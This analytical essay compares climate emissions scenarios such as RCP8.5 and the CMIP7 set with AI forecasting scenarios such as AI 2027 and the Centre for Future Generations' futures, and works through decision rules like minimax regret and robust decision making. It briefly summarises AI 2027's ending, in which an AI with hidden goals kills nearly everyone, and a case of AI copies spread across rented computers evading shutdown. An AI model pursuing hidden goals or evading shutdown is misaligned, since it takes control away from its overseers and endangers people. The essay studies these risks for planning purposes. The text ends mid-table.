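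In *Emissions*, published in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Scientific American reported a related worry, that unreasonable scenarios could make global climate targets look harder to reach than they are. But the climate scientist Michael Mann called *Emissions* "misleading". In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt did not object to dropping the label "business as usual" but did not think the issue very substantive.

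Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" changes estimates of how much progress has been made. Under current policies, the world is heading for about 1.7°C less warming in 2100 than under RCP8.5. If RCP8.5 was business as usual, policy and technology have already prevented all 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues think they have prevented about 0.7°C, because the average baseline scenario led to about 3.5°C of warming.

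The critics of the label concede that nobody can know where the world would have gone, and their estimate averages scenarios that nobody designed to be equally likely, much as the researchers in *Science* did in 2001. The estimate has some independent support, since the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker had put baseline warming at 3.5 and 3.6°C before the Paris Agreement of 2015. The average is surely a better guess than the most extreme pathway, but even these critics had to weight the scenarios to answer a practical question.

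### Unlikely and useless are different complaints

Hausfather and Peters objected to presenting RCP8.5 as likely. In the dispute that followed, people confused whether the scenario is likely with whether it is useful.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended RCP8.5 as a useful tool for measuring physical climate risk, especially in the near and medium term. Much of their case concerned its accuracy. They say in a Woodwell Climate Research Center press release, *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, that RCP8.5 came within 1 per cent of total emissions since 2005 and is the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Critics replied that, by the same test, two middle scenarios from a newer set fitted near-term emissions much better than RCP8.5's successor. Schwalm and colleagues maintained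 their position in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, subtitled "RCP8.5 is neither problematic nor misleading".

A close match between a pathway's total emissions and the world's over 15 years is weak evidence that the pathway will hold until 2100. Suppose a pathway has annual emissions of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 units, and the world emits 32, 34, 35, 35 and 34. Both add up to 170, but only the pathway's emissions are still growing at the end. Something like this happened with RCP8.5. McSweeney and colleagues report that over the past decade emissions have followed RCP4.5 more closely.

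The match is more relevant to an engineer who needs to know about the climate of 2040, and Schwalm and colleagues stressed such shorter horizons. But they also called the pathway's emissions in 2100 "highly plausible", and that claim needs a different argument.

Sarofim and colleagues estimated the probability directly. They took 10,000 emissions projections, built from experts' judgments about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They ran these through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, which gives about ten million combinations. The table shows how often forcing exceeded two levels.

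| Forcing above | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 watts per square metre | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
| 8.5 watts per square metre | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |

Emissions in 2100 exceeded those of RCP8.5's successor in only three of 10,000 projections, so the estimated chance of 0.03 per cent is very rough. The chance of exceeding the forcing is higher because warming may cause land and oceans to absorb less carbon dioxide, and may add methane to the air. Someone who rejects RCP8.5 because the world will never burn that much coal therefore overlooks other ways of reaching the same forcing.

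Sarofim and colleagues find the high pathway useful even at a probability of half a per cent. Researchers who estimate the damage from each degree of warming need a hot scenario, because some of their methods can't extrapolate beyond the hottest one they have. Most detailed climate projections also end in 2100, so a very hot 2100 in a model can stand in for a later year when such heat is more likely. For the damage estimates, the scenario would be useful even if nobody believed it could happen this century, because it helps calibrate the methods.

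Probability matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on disaster protection. For general climate analysis, Sarofim and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 per cent, but accept that others could choose differently. A forcing of 8.5 does not meet this threshold in 2100 but does in 2150.

Authors can use a high scenario without calling it likely. The 2024 study *Distribution of economic damages due to climate-driven sea-level rise across European regions* uses the high pathway to examine how European industries would cope under severe conditions, and states that this does not imply a prediction.

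### The new high scenario

In April 2026 the team that designs scenarios for the world's main climate models replaced the old set. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven new scenarios, named after their emissions, from Very Low to High. The team now considers the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible because of climate policy, cheaper renewable energy and recent trends.

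They call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", which sets a minimum probability without giving a number. They decline to assign probabilities because, they say, this would require subjective judgments that other researchers don't widely share. But they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in the middle, because they designed the extremes to be as high and as low as is plausible.

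Van Vuuren and colleagues also try to stop readers from treating a scenario as a forecast. They say that High assumes governments undo their climate policies, so it is not business as usual, and that Medium continues the policies of 2025 but is not the "most likely" scenario. No scenario in the set assumes a world that never had climate policy, which was the type of baseline that people mistook for a forecast.

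Readers may soon disregard the warning about Medium. Van Vuuren himself told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is on course for 2.5 to 3°C of warming, and Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that Medium leads to 2.9°C. A reader who puts those statements together will probably take Medium as the forecast. That would be a smaller mistake than using RCP8.5 as one, but Medium assumes that policy won't change for 75 years, which no government expects.

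Hausfather's central estimate of warming in the High scenario is 3.3°C in 2100. High's total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half those of SSP5-8.5. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate responds more strongly than expected, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* (2026). Hausfather and colleagues find that by 2150, High roughly matches the warming of the old RCP8.5.

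In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues answer that the IPCC did not create the scenario in question, RCP8.5, and that scenarios are not predictions. Both points are correct, but readers who had heard scientists call RCP8.5 "business as usual" for years could understandably mistake it for a prediction. A 2025 White House order had been more accurate on this point, noting that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as likely.

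Scientists who work on scenarios still disagree about how plausible RCP8.5 was originally. Van Vuuren says it was always meant as a low-probability scenario. Chris Smith, one of his co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that it wasn't implausible in 2010 but that the world has since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues think a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible. If the developers had published even a rough probability in 2011, people could now look up how likely they had thought it was.

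### What the writers of AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a more direct attempt to predict what will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. OpenBrain has superhuman AI programmers by March 2027, and AI far surpasses people by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead with a system that has hidden goals, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

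AI 2027 calls its story a best guess. This is a stronger claim than the climate teams made for any of their scenarios, but it doesn't mean the authors thought the story would probably come true. A note added to the website in November 2025 explains that when the story was published, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their median dates were somewhat later.

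An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI the following chances of arriving:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 45% |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but sees a 70 per cent chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The probability that it has arrived doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029. The 20 per cent applies only to the date, so the full story, which also includes hidden goals and a race between companies and countries, must be less likely.

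Many readers took *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. In January 2026, after its authors had published a new model with later dates, the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. A headline in the business magazine *Inc.* claimed that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, this happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The authors replied that they had always been highly uncertain and had never confidently predicted a particular year.

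Kokotajlo's view changed modestly. His median was 2028 at publication, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. A few headlines can't show what most readers believed, and AI 2027 was easy to misunderstand because it had a year in its title. But its authors had qualified their forecast, and some journalists dropped the qualification. Publishing probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will use them, especially if the numbers are harder to find than the story.

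Some critics did treat the dates in AI 2027 as a forecast to check. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal examined the model behind the dates and argued that the early ones depended more on the assumed shape of a growth curve than on the data. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. This useful exchange was possible only because they had published their model alongside the story.

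### Grading one detailed story

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the story's predictions for 2025. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, and estimated very roughly that measurable progress had gone at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the story, for example, AI agents score about 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025. Leading models actually scored about 75 per cent that August and about 81 per cent by the end of the year.

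At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a year of real time covers about eight months of the story. Superhuman programmers arrive 23 months after publication in the story, so at this pace they would arrive after about 35 months (23 / 0.65), in March 2028. But it would be unwise to rely on that date, because the grades cover only 2025 and the story's pace isn't constant, as AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The overall figure also depends on which measures the authors included and how they combined them, and they were grading their own predictions.

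The bigger limitation is that people don't argue about the predictions for 2025. Someone who expected AI progress to slow in 2028 could also have predicted better programming agents in 2025, so their arrival doesn't favour *AI 2027* over a slowdown. Similarly, RCP8.5 matched total emissions to within 1 per cent for 15 years, but the scenario designers then abandoned its high end as implausible. The most informative predictions in *AI 2027* concern when AI greatly accelerates its own development and whether the resulting systems have hidden goals.

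Grading can still expose a bad model early. If programming agents had not improved at all in 2025, the authors would have had to explain why the rest of the story should happen even close to schedule. Grading can also help a planner decide what to watch by showing which parts are behind. But it can't show whether the authors' probabilities were right. If somebody gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and AGI doesn't arrive that year, the forecast may still have been good. Judging it would require many such forecasts from the same people, and *AI 2027* is only one story.

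### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate researchers know much of the physics that links emissions to warming, and they can test their models against long records of temperature and carbon dioxide, so Hausfather can give a warming range of 2.6 to 4.4°C for the High scenario. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for *AI 2027*, because no established model calculates from computing power whether an AI system will acquire hidden goals.

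The advantage is smaller for the probability of the scenarios themselves. How much coal people will burn in 2080 depends on politics, prices and inventions. Sarofim and colleagues used emissions projections that came from expert judgment. They find that from the middle of the century, uncertainty about emissions contributes more to the uncertainty in forcing than uncertainty about the climate system does. So a probability for RCP8.5 depends partly on the same kind of judgment as a probability for AGI in 2027, though the climate experts have more history to draw on.

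The time scales also differ. Nobody will know until 2100 whether a scenario for that year was right, so the arguments about RCP8.5 had to rely on trends and on what the scenario was meant to represent. *AI 2027* set dates that readers could check within three years. That makes the story easier to test, but it also makes a missed date look like a refutation, even though a company that reached the same capabilities in 2030 would face the same choice between racing ahead and slowing down.

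## Choosing scenarios by their effect on a decision

If *AI 2027* can help someone prepare for a choice even when its dates are wrong, planners could judge a scenario by how it affects a decision and treat its likelihood as only one part of that judgment.

### When a scenario matters

Almost any scenario can seem relevant to almost any decision, so the idea needs an exact definition. Let *A* be the available options, *S* the set of scenarios and *d* the rule a planner uses to choose. A scenario *s* matters to the decision if

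d(*A*, *S*) ≠ d(*A*, *S* without *s*).

A scenario *s* affects a decision if the planner would choose a different option without it. Planners are often unsure of the losses and probabilities, so they can keep *s* if leaving it out would change the choice under at least some reasonable estimates.

A government deciding how much to prepare for advanced AI might consider three worlds, in which AI progress slows, continues at its present pace or takes off. The table uses invented figures to show the total loss in each world, including the cost of preparing.

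| | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| Modest preparation | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The regret of an option in a given world is its loss minus the smallest loss any option has in that world. In the take-off world, making no preparation has a loss of 100 and the smallest loss is 35, so the regret of making no preparation is 100 − 35 = 65.

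| Regret | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest | Largest without take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Modest preparation | 5 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 22 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. With all three worlds in the set, that option is modest preparation, whose largest regret is 25. If somebody removes take-off as implausible, the rule picks no preparation, which has no regret in either of the remaining worlds. The government then goes from modest preparation to none because of one judgment about plausibility, and it may never have discussed how much harm take-off would do.

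Leaving out the slow world also changes the choice. The largest regret of full preparation falls to 22, while that of modest preparation stays at 25, so a government following the rule would choose full preparation. The only world the government could leave out without changing its choice is the one in which progress continues, which many people would call the most likely of the three.

However, removing scenarios one at a time can mislead planners. If the set contained two versions of take-off with the same losses, removing either one would not change the choice, so a planner might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would change it. Planners should therefore test similar scenarios as a group before dropping any of them.

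### How rough a probability can be

Minimax regret ignores likelihood, so it would select modest preparation even if take-off had a one in a million chance, which seems too cautious. Another rule that needs no probabilities is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is full preparation, at 35. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, reports that researchers use both rules under deep uncertainty but that the worst-case rule is often too conservative. In the example, full preparation loses 25 more than modest preparation in the slow world and 20 more if progress continues, but 25 less in take-off.

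A government that wants to take likelihood into account needs a probability, but not a precise one. Let *p* be the probability of take-off, and split the rest equally between the other two worlds. The expected losses are:

- no preparation: 4(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 4 + 96*p*
- modest preparation: 7.5(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 7.5 + 52.5*p*
- full preparation: 30(1 − *p*) + 35*p* = 30 + 5*p*

Modest preparation beats no preparation when *p*, the chance of take-off, is above 3.5/43.5, or about 8 per cent. It beats full preparation when *p* is below 22.5/47.5, or about 47 per cent. An adviser who puts *p* at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent should therefore both recommend modest preparation.

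The equal split between the other worlds isn't very important either. If all the remaining probability goes to the slow world, modest preparation is best between about 11 and 50 per cent. If it all goes to continued progress, the range is about 5 to 44 per cent. Between about 11 and 44 per cent, modest preparation is best however the government divides the rest.

The same sums show the value of considering take-off at all. At a probability of 20 per cent, a government that ignored take-off would choose no preparation and face an expected loss of 23.2. If it considered take-off, it would choose modest preparation, which lowers the expected loss by 5.2, to 18. At 5 per cent, considering take-off would not lower the expected loss, because no preparation is the best choice anyway.

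### Starting from the plan

With three options and three worlds, a planner can do all this by hand. *Robust decision making* is a method that does something similar with hundreds or thousands of worlds. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it.

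The method has four steps. The participants first agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model many times under different assumptions and record how the plan performs. Next, they search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Finally, the participants compare ways to repair the plan and decide which are worth the cost. They can then repeat the steps with the improved plan.

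The scenarios come from the third step. A group using intuitive logics writes its scenarios first and then tests plans in them, whereas here a scenario describes the conditions under which a particular plan fails. Lempert (2020) argues for this order because experts who choose scenarios at the start can be biased or inconsistent, and their scenarios may have no connection to the decision. Even if each scenario is good, together they may not be the best small set.

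Analysts call the search *scenario discovery*. Suppose they run a model of AI incidents 1,000 times and a government's response plan fails in 200 of the runs. The usual algorithm starts with a box that contains every run, so 20 per cent of them are failures. It then cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, such as the tenth of the runs with the slowest AI progress, choosing whichever slice's removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this many times.

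Say the analysts stop at a box of 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Two figures describe how good the box is:

- coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150/200 = 75 per cent
- density = failures in the box / runs in the box = 150/180 = 83 per cent

In plain language, the box might describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up at least threefold and companies report fewer than half of serious incidents. Officials know why they should consider this scenario, although it misses 50 of the failures and includes 30 runs in which the plan works.

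Narrowing the box further usually raises density and lowers coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to one of the software packages for this work, gives an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. One box contains only cases of interest, so its density is 100 per cent, but it covers just 51 per cent of them. The box is also defined by limits on six variables, which is a lot to turn into a story. Analysts may prefer a box with lower density that they can describe in two or three conditions.

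The density of 83 per cent depends on which assumptions the analysts fed into the model and how often, so it isn't the plan's chance of failing in those conditions. If they had assumed fast AI progress in more of the 1,000 runs, the plan would probably have failed in more of them. The government still has to ask how likely the conditions in the box are, but now only for a few conditions that affect its plan.

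### Water and terrorism insurance

Lempert and colleagues give an example in which the method helped a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Researchers at RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure when its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

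Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination. Rainfall had to fall by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain reaching groundwater had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. A workshop might well have written a scenario about drought, but it would have had trouble finding this combination through discussion.

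The agency then looked for ways to fix the plan. In the model, keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown, and correcting it if so, cut the failures from 120 to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years cut them to 25, and the agency chose this version.

Regular checks suit water planning because shortages usually develop over years, but a take-off in AI could be over before the next five-yearly review. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. A plan that depends on monitoring also needs somebody to act on the results. Sarma and colleagues doubt that officials can rely on automatic triggers for this, because AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and policy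 did not change dramatically after any one of these events.

The other case shows how leaving out one possibility can reverse a conclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated in 2007 whether to renew the programme, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the programme, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

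RAND's researchers varied 17 factors over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If Congress covered almost any share, renewing the programme saved taxpayers money. The futures in which Congress pays matter in the sense defined above, because a planner who left them out would reach the opposite conclusion.

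Congress renewed the programme, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. They were judging their own work, and Congress might have voted the same way without it. But the analysis has an advantage over a single estimate, because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to dispute.

### From nine questions to five AI scenarios

Planners can also judge relevance without a computer model. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, began with 25 factors that could change an important choice, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. It kept nine that seemed as causally independent as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Two of these are whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether anyone can download the weights of a very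 large model, meaning the numbers needed to run it.

Nine questions with two possible answers each give 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gave reasons for some of the exclusions, which GO-Science did not do for its 2023 set. CFG thought an all-out AI race between the United States and China was unrealistic unless AI could speed up AI research. It expected AI systems to be less capable in worlds where research isn't automated, so it paid less attention there to whether developers can make those systems share their goals.

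CFG published four such exclusions, which leave 210 of the 512 combinations if applied literally. To narrow these further, the team grouped them by similarity and asked whether changing one factor within a group would alter the scenario's policy implications. If not, it did not write a separate scenario. This comes close to the exact definition of usefulness, although the team relied on discussion rather than a table of losses.

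*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. CFG first produced ten narratives, then revised them with a group of 20 outside experts. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict. Some experts thought a long stand-off more realistic, and CFG kept both endings because they call for different policies. CFG considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it.

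One exclusion had nothing to do with plausibility. CFG left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because it considered misuse more relevant to policy. (The published list labels the excluded pair as open models with inadequate guardrails. This is probably a slip, since it describes the misuse that CFG wanted to keep.)

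A harmless world can be just as relevant to a decision as a harmful one. Suppose a ban on publishing powerful models causes a loss of 10 in every world. Without a ban, the loss is 50 if the models are misused and zero if they aren't. A government that considers only the world with misuse will always choose the ban. If it considers both worlds, it should choose the ban only if it thinks the chance of misuse is above 20 per cent. The world without misuse is therefore relevant under the exact definition, and CFG's exclusion of such worlds makes a ban look better than it may be.

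One of the published endings, A bright winter, describes people benefiting from free models. But in that story, companies release only older models or smaller ones that can run on phones and laptops. So a government can't learn from it what would be lost by banning the most powerful ones.

### Plausible, consequential and challenging

Sarma and colleagues combine usefulness with plausibility. In their 2026 report for RAND, they advise planners to focus on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", especially those for which nobody has prepared adequately. They think preparing for hard scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and warn against planning around a future because it is comfortable and seems probable.

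The claim about tools is often, but not always, true. A team that can test AI systems for dangerous capabilities will be useful whether progress is fast or slow. But in the example of the three levels of preparation, full preparation does best in take-off, while in the slow world it scores 30 lower than doing nothing. Whether a tool for a hard world is worth having in an easy one therefore depends on its downsides there.

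People often argue that a government should prepare for early AGI because too little preparation would do far more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues reply that early regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They add that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of spending on precaution.

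Their solution is to separate investments by how much the value of each depends on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense mainly if it arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late. This helps sort policies, but it leaves open how much to spend on the investments that are worthwhile either way. In the example, both modest and full preparation might consist entirely of measures useful in every scenario.

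A scenario can also be consequential without helping anyone choose among the options under consideration. Adding a world to the example in which all three options lose 100 leaves the minimax-regret choice unchanged, because each option has zero regret in that world. The worst-case rule can no longer rank the options, because they all have the same worst case. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within a very few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin at once and give priority to actions they can complete quickly, so the scenario is useful because it leads to a different kind of option.

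### Whether scenarios change experts' choices

All this assumes that people will act on what they learn from a scenario. The workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran for American transport agencies offer some evidence. In the first, at a state transport department, experts assessed 16 possible investments and changed 189 of their 343 answers (55 per cent) after considering several scenarios.

An answer counted as changed even if only the expert's confidence had moved, so the effect may be smaller than it sounds. Recommendations to invest fell by a net 25, from 274 to 249. A larger share of the judgments changed at the port in the second workshop, but experts there rated their confidence on a seven-point scale instead of a four-point one, which gave them more ways to answer differently. Without a control group, nobody knows how many answers would have changed if the experts had simply filled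 in the same form twice.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Some experts at the port changed a judgment after working with a single scenario. Of these changes, 63 per cent were favourable when the expert's group had found the investment useful in that scenario, and 69 per cent were unfavourable when the group had found it wasteful. Each expert had a vote in the group's assessment, so the assessment and the changes aren't fully independent, but random changes would be unlikely to produce such a clear pattern.

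Experts who were certain at the start changed their minds least. About 36 per cent of their judgments changed in each workshop, compared with roughly 70 per cent at lower levels of confidence in the first workshop. This may be partly because someone who is already certain can't become more so. Still, the result suggests that a take-off scenario will have least effect on an official who is sure that take-off won't happen.

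The third workshop, at a federal agency, comes closest to measuring decisions. In it, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, with four options that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for the whole category. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

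The questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed what the scenario exercise was supposed to teach them. They also weren't responsible for carrying out their recommendations. The workshops suggest that scenarios can change which option people prefer, but not that the new choice is better, which might take 30 years to find out.

### Options that nobody has proposed

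A planner who follows the exact definition takes the list of options as given, and the list may be poor. Suppose the government were comparing only two retraining schemes, and both lost 100 in take-off. The planner would drop take-off because it makes no difference to the choice, even though a loss of 100 under both schemes is a good reason to look for a third option. A planner should therefore ask whether a scenario suggests a new option before asking whether it changes the choice among existing ones.

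Robust decision making allows for this, because participants can add options each time they repeat the steps. The water agency started with a fixed 25-year plan and ended with one that it would revise every five years. In a workshop that uses a fixed list of options, participants can add new ones only if the organisers plan for it.

Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option the government would never choose can change its choice among the others. If a crash programme with losses of 60, 60 and 25 is added to the three levels of preparation, the government would never choose it under this rule, because its regret in the slow world is 60. But the programme lowers the smallest available loss in take-off from 35 to 25, which raises the largest regret of modest preparation from 25 to 35. The largest regret of full preparation stays at 30, so the government switches from modest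 to full preparation.

Expected loss doesn't have this flaw, because adding the crash programme doesn't change the other options' expected losses. A planner who uses minimax regret should at least check whether the answer depends on an option nobody seriously intends to choose.

### Losses without a trusted model

The water agency had a model of rainfall, groundwater and demand, but for transformative AI, Sarma and colleagues find no models with validated parameters that connect technical capabilities to changes in society. Even the effect of AI on programmers' productivity is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers worked 19 per cent slower with AI tools, possibly because they were still learning to use them. Such studies mostly tested tools well behind the best available. If researchers can't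 agree on how AI affects a programmer's productivity, any figure for the effect of take-off on the whole economy deserves little confidence.

Defenders of robust decision making reply that their model doesn't have to predict correctly, because they use it to find out what follows from different assumptions and can vary the doubtful ones. This is a good reply when the model contains the right factors and only their values are in doubt, but it is weaker when the model leaves out something important. The algorithm can find a box defined by AI progress and incident reporting, but it can't show that hidden goals matter if no run includes them.

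It also helps to see which figures the choice depends on. To choose between no preparation and modest preparation, the government needs to know how much modest preparation would reduce the loss in take-off, not the total loss. In the example the reduction is 100 − 60 = 40. If it were only 10, modest preparation would still lose 90, and it would be the best option only if the probability of take-off were between about 26 and 29 per cent. Below that range the government should do nothing, and above it full preparation would be better.

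A rough probability of take-off is enough to choose a policy only when the government has a fairly good idea of what its policies would achieve. The debate about AI scenarios concentrates on how likely take-off is, but for this choice it may be more useful to study whether a shutdown team or a system of inspections would work if take-off happened. Researchers can begin to test this with exercises and current AI systems, without a model of the economy after AGI.

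### Whose decision it is

A scenario that is useful to one organisation may be useless to another. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that generates scenarios after the user enters the organisation's concerns. In one case the concern was a manufacturer's stock of parts, and the program searched for ways closed or diverted shipping routes could affect it. A port or a sailors' union would have entered different concerns and might have received different scenarios.

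Starting from conditions on 1 January 2021, the program's scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. They missed the production stops that followed in January 2024. The result is encouraging, but the test was weak because the researchers already knew about these events when they designed the program.

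If relevance depends on the organisation, a sponsor can influence the scenarios without telling anyone to lie. In the example of the three levels of preparation, a company that opposes preparation only has to persuade the government that take-off is a distraction. A contractor that wants full preparation can say the same about the slow world. Either could describe leaving out a scenario as a focus on what matters for policy. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations from its expert group to keep the work independent of commercial interests. This reduces one source of influence, but think tanks and governments also favour particular policies.

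A sponsor who wants full preparation could also invent a scenario in which full preparation loses 35 and the other options lose 1,000. Full preparation then wins under minimax regret, however unlikely that scenario is. The scenario passes the test of usefulness because it changes the choice. Only a judgment about its plausibility or probability can keep it out, so usefulness can't be the only condition for admitting a scenario.

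Plausibility is open to the same abuse, since a sponsor can choose experts who find its preferred scenarios plausible. But if a planner publishes the options, the losses and the scenarios left out, an opponent can add an omitted scenario and see whether the choice changes. In the insurance debate, this kind of check showed that the official estimates depended on the assumption that a future Congress would pay nothing.

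## Extreme AI worlds as stress tests

A sponsor can force a choice by inventing a disaster in which only one option works, so planners need some limit on how extreme their scenarios can be. But planners who consider only what seems credible today may never find out where a plan breaks. A stress test checks how a plan performs in deliberately hard conditions. The argument for including AI worlds that many officials would call implausible goes as follows:

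1. Plans tend to fail at the edges, in conditions far from those their authors expected.
2. Preparation for a hard world also helps in milder ones.
3. Considering an extreme world is cheap.
4. So planners should test an AI strategy in extreme worlds, including some that seem implausible.

### Plans that met the wrong conditions

Banks ran stress tests before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, but the tests were too mild. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, published in 2009 by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, reports that the tests had not produced large losses compared with the banks' capital or their actual losses in the crisis. A bank that passes a mild test may take more risks than one that never ran a test.

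The UK's plan for a pandemic failed in a different way. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, reports the Inquiry's finding that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease rather than stopping its spread. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the finding that nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and that the government "virtually abandoned" its 2011 influenza plan as soon as it faced the real pandemic.

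Officials had considered a coronavirus pandemic and advised that it might kill up to 100 people, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2023). By the time of the debate, he said, about 211,000 people had died.

These cases support a modified version of the first premise, that plans fail in conditions the planners left out, which need not be extreme. The banks' tests were too mild, whereas the government had planned for a severe pandemic of the wrong kind. The Inquiry denied that COVID-19 was a black swan, meaning an event nobody could have foreseen, and said that officials could and should have assessed the risk of a new disease. They could have found the gap in their plans with a scenario that experts already thought plausible.

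The same could happen with AI. A team that practises shutting down one large system in one company's data centre might fail against thousands of small copies on rented computers, even if the copies are less capable. Planners would miss this if they only varied their scenarios by making the single system more powerful.

### Dator's ridiculous ideas

The futures researcher Jim Dator goes further than the first premise. One of his half-joking laws in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* (Dator, 1995) is that any useful idea about the future "should appear to be ridiculous". He reasons that new technologies make new behaviour possible, which offends beliefs people formed around older technologies. Much of the future therefore looks stupid or impossible at first, then becomes familiar and finally normal. He concludes that the future people consider most likely is often one of the least likely.

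Even if Dator's law is true, it does little to help planners choose among ridiculous ideas. Suppose a planner collects 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are useful. All 10 seem ridiculous, as the law requires, but so do 890 of the useless ones. The chance that a ridiculous idea is useful is then 10 in 900, or 1.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for an idea picked at random. The law would help more if few useless ideas seemed ridiculous, but that seems unlikely.

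Taken literally, the law also implies that planners should discard every idea that seems sensible. Few people find a slowdown in AI progress ridiculous, yet leaving it out changed the choice among three levels of preparation in the earlier example.

Dator accepts that some ideas deserve ridicule, but he also gives futurists the job of making a ridiculous idea plausible and actionable by finding evidence and writing scenarios of how it could develop. He therefore expects plausibility at the end of the work. A group using intuitive logics can reject an idea before anyone has done that work.

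### Unlikely, unfamiliar, incoherent and impossible

People use "implausible" for several different faults, and some of them matter more than others for a stress test. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of world | Example | Can it test a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | The three largest AI companies lose their main data centres in the same week | Yes |
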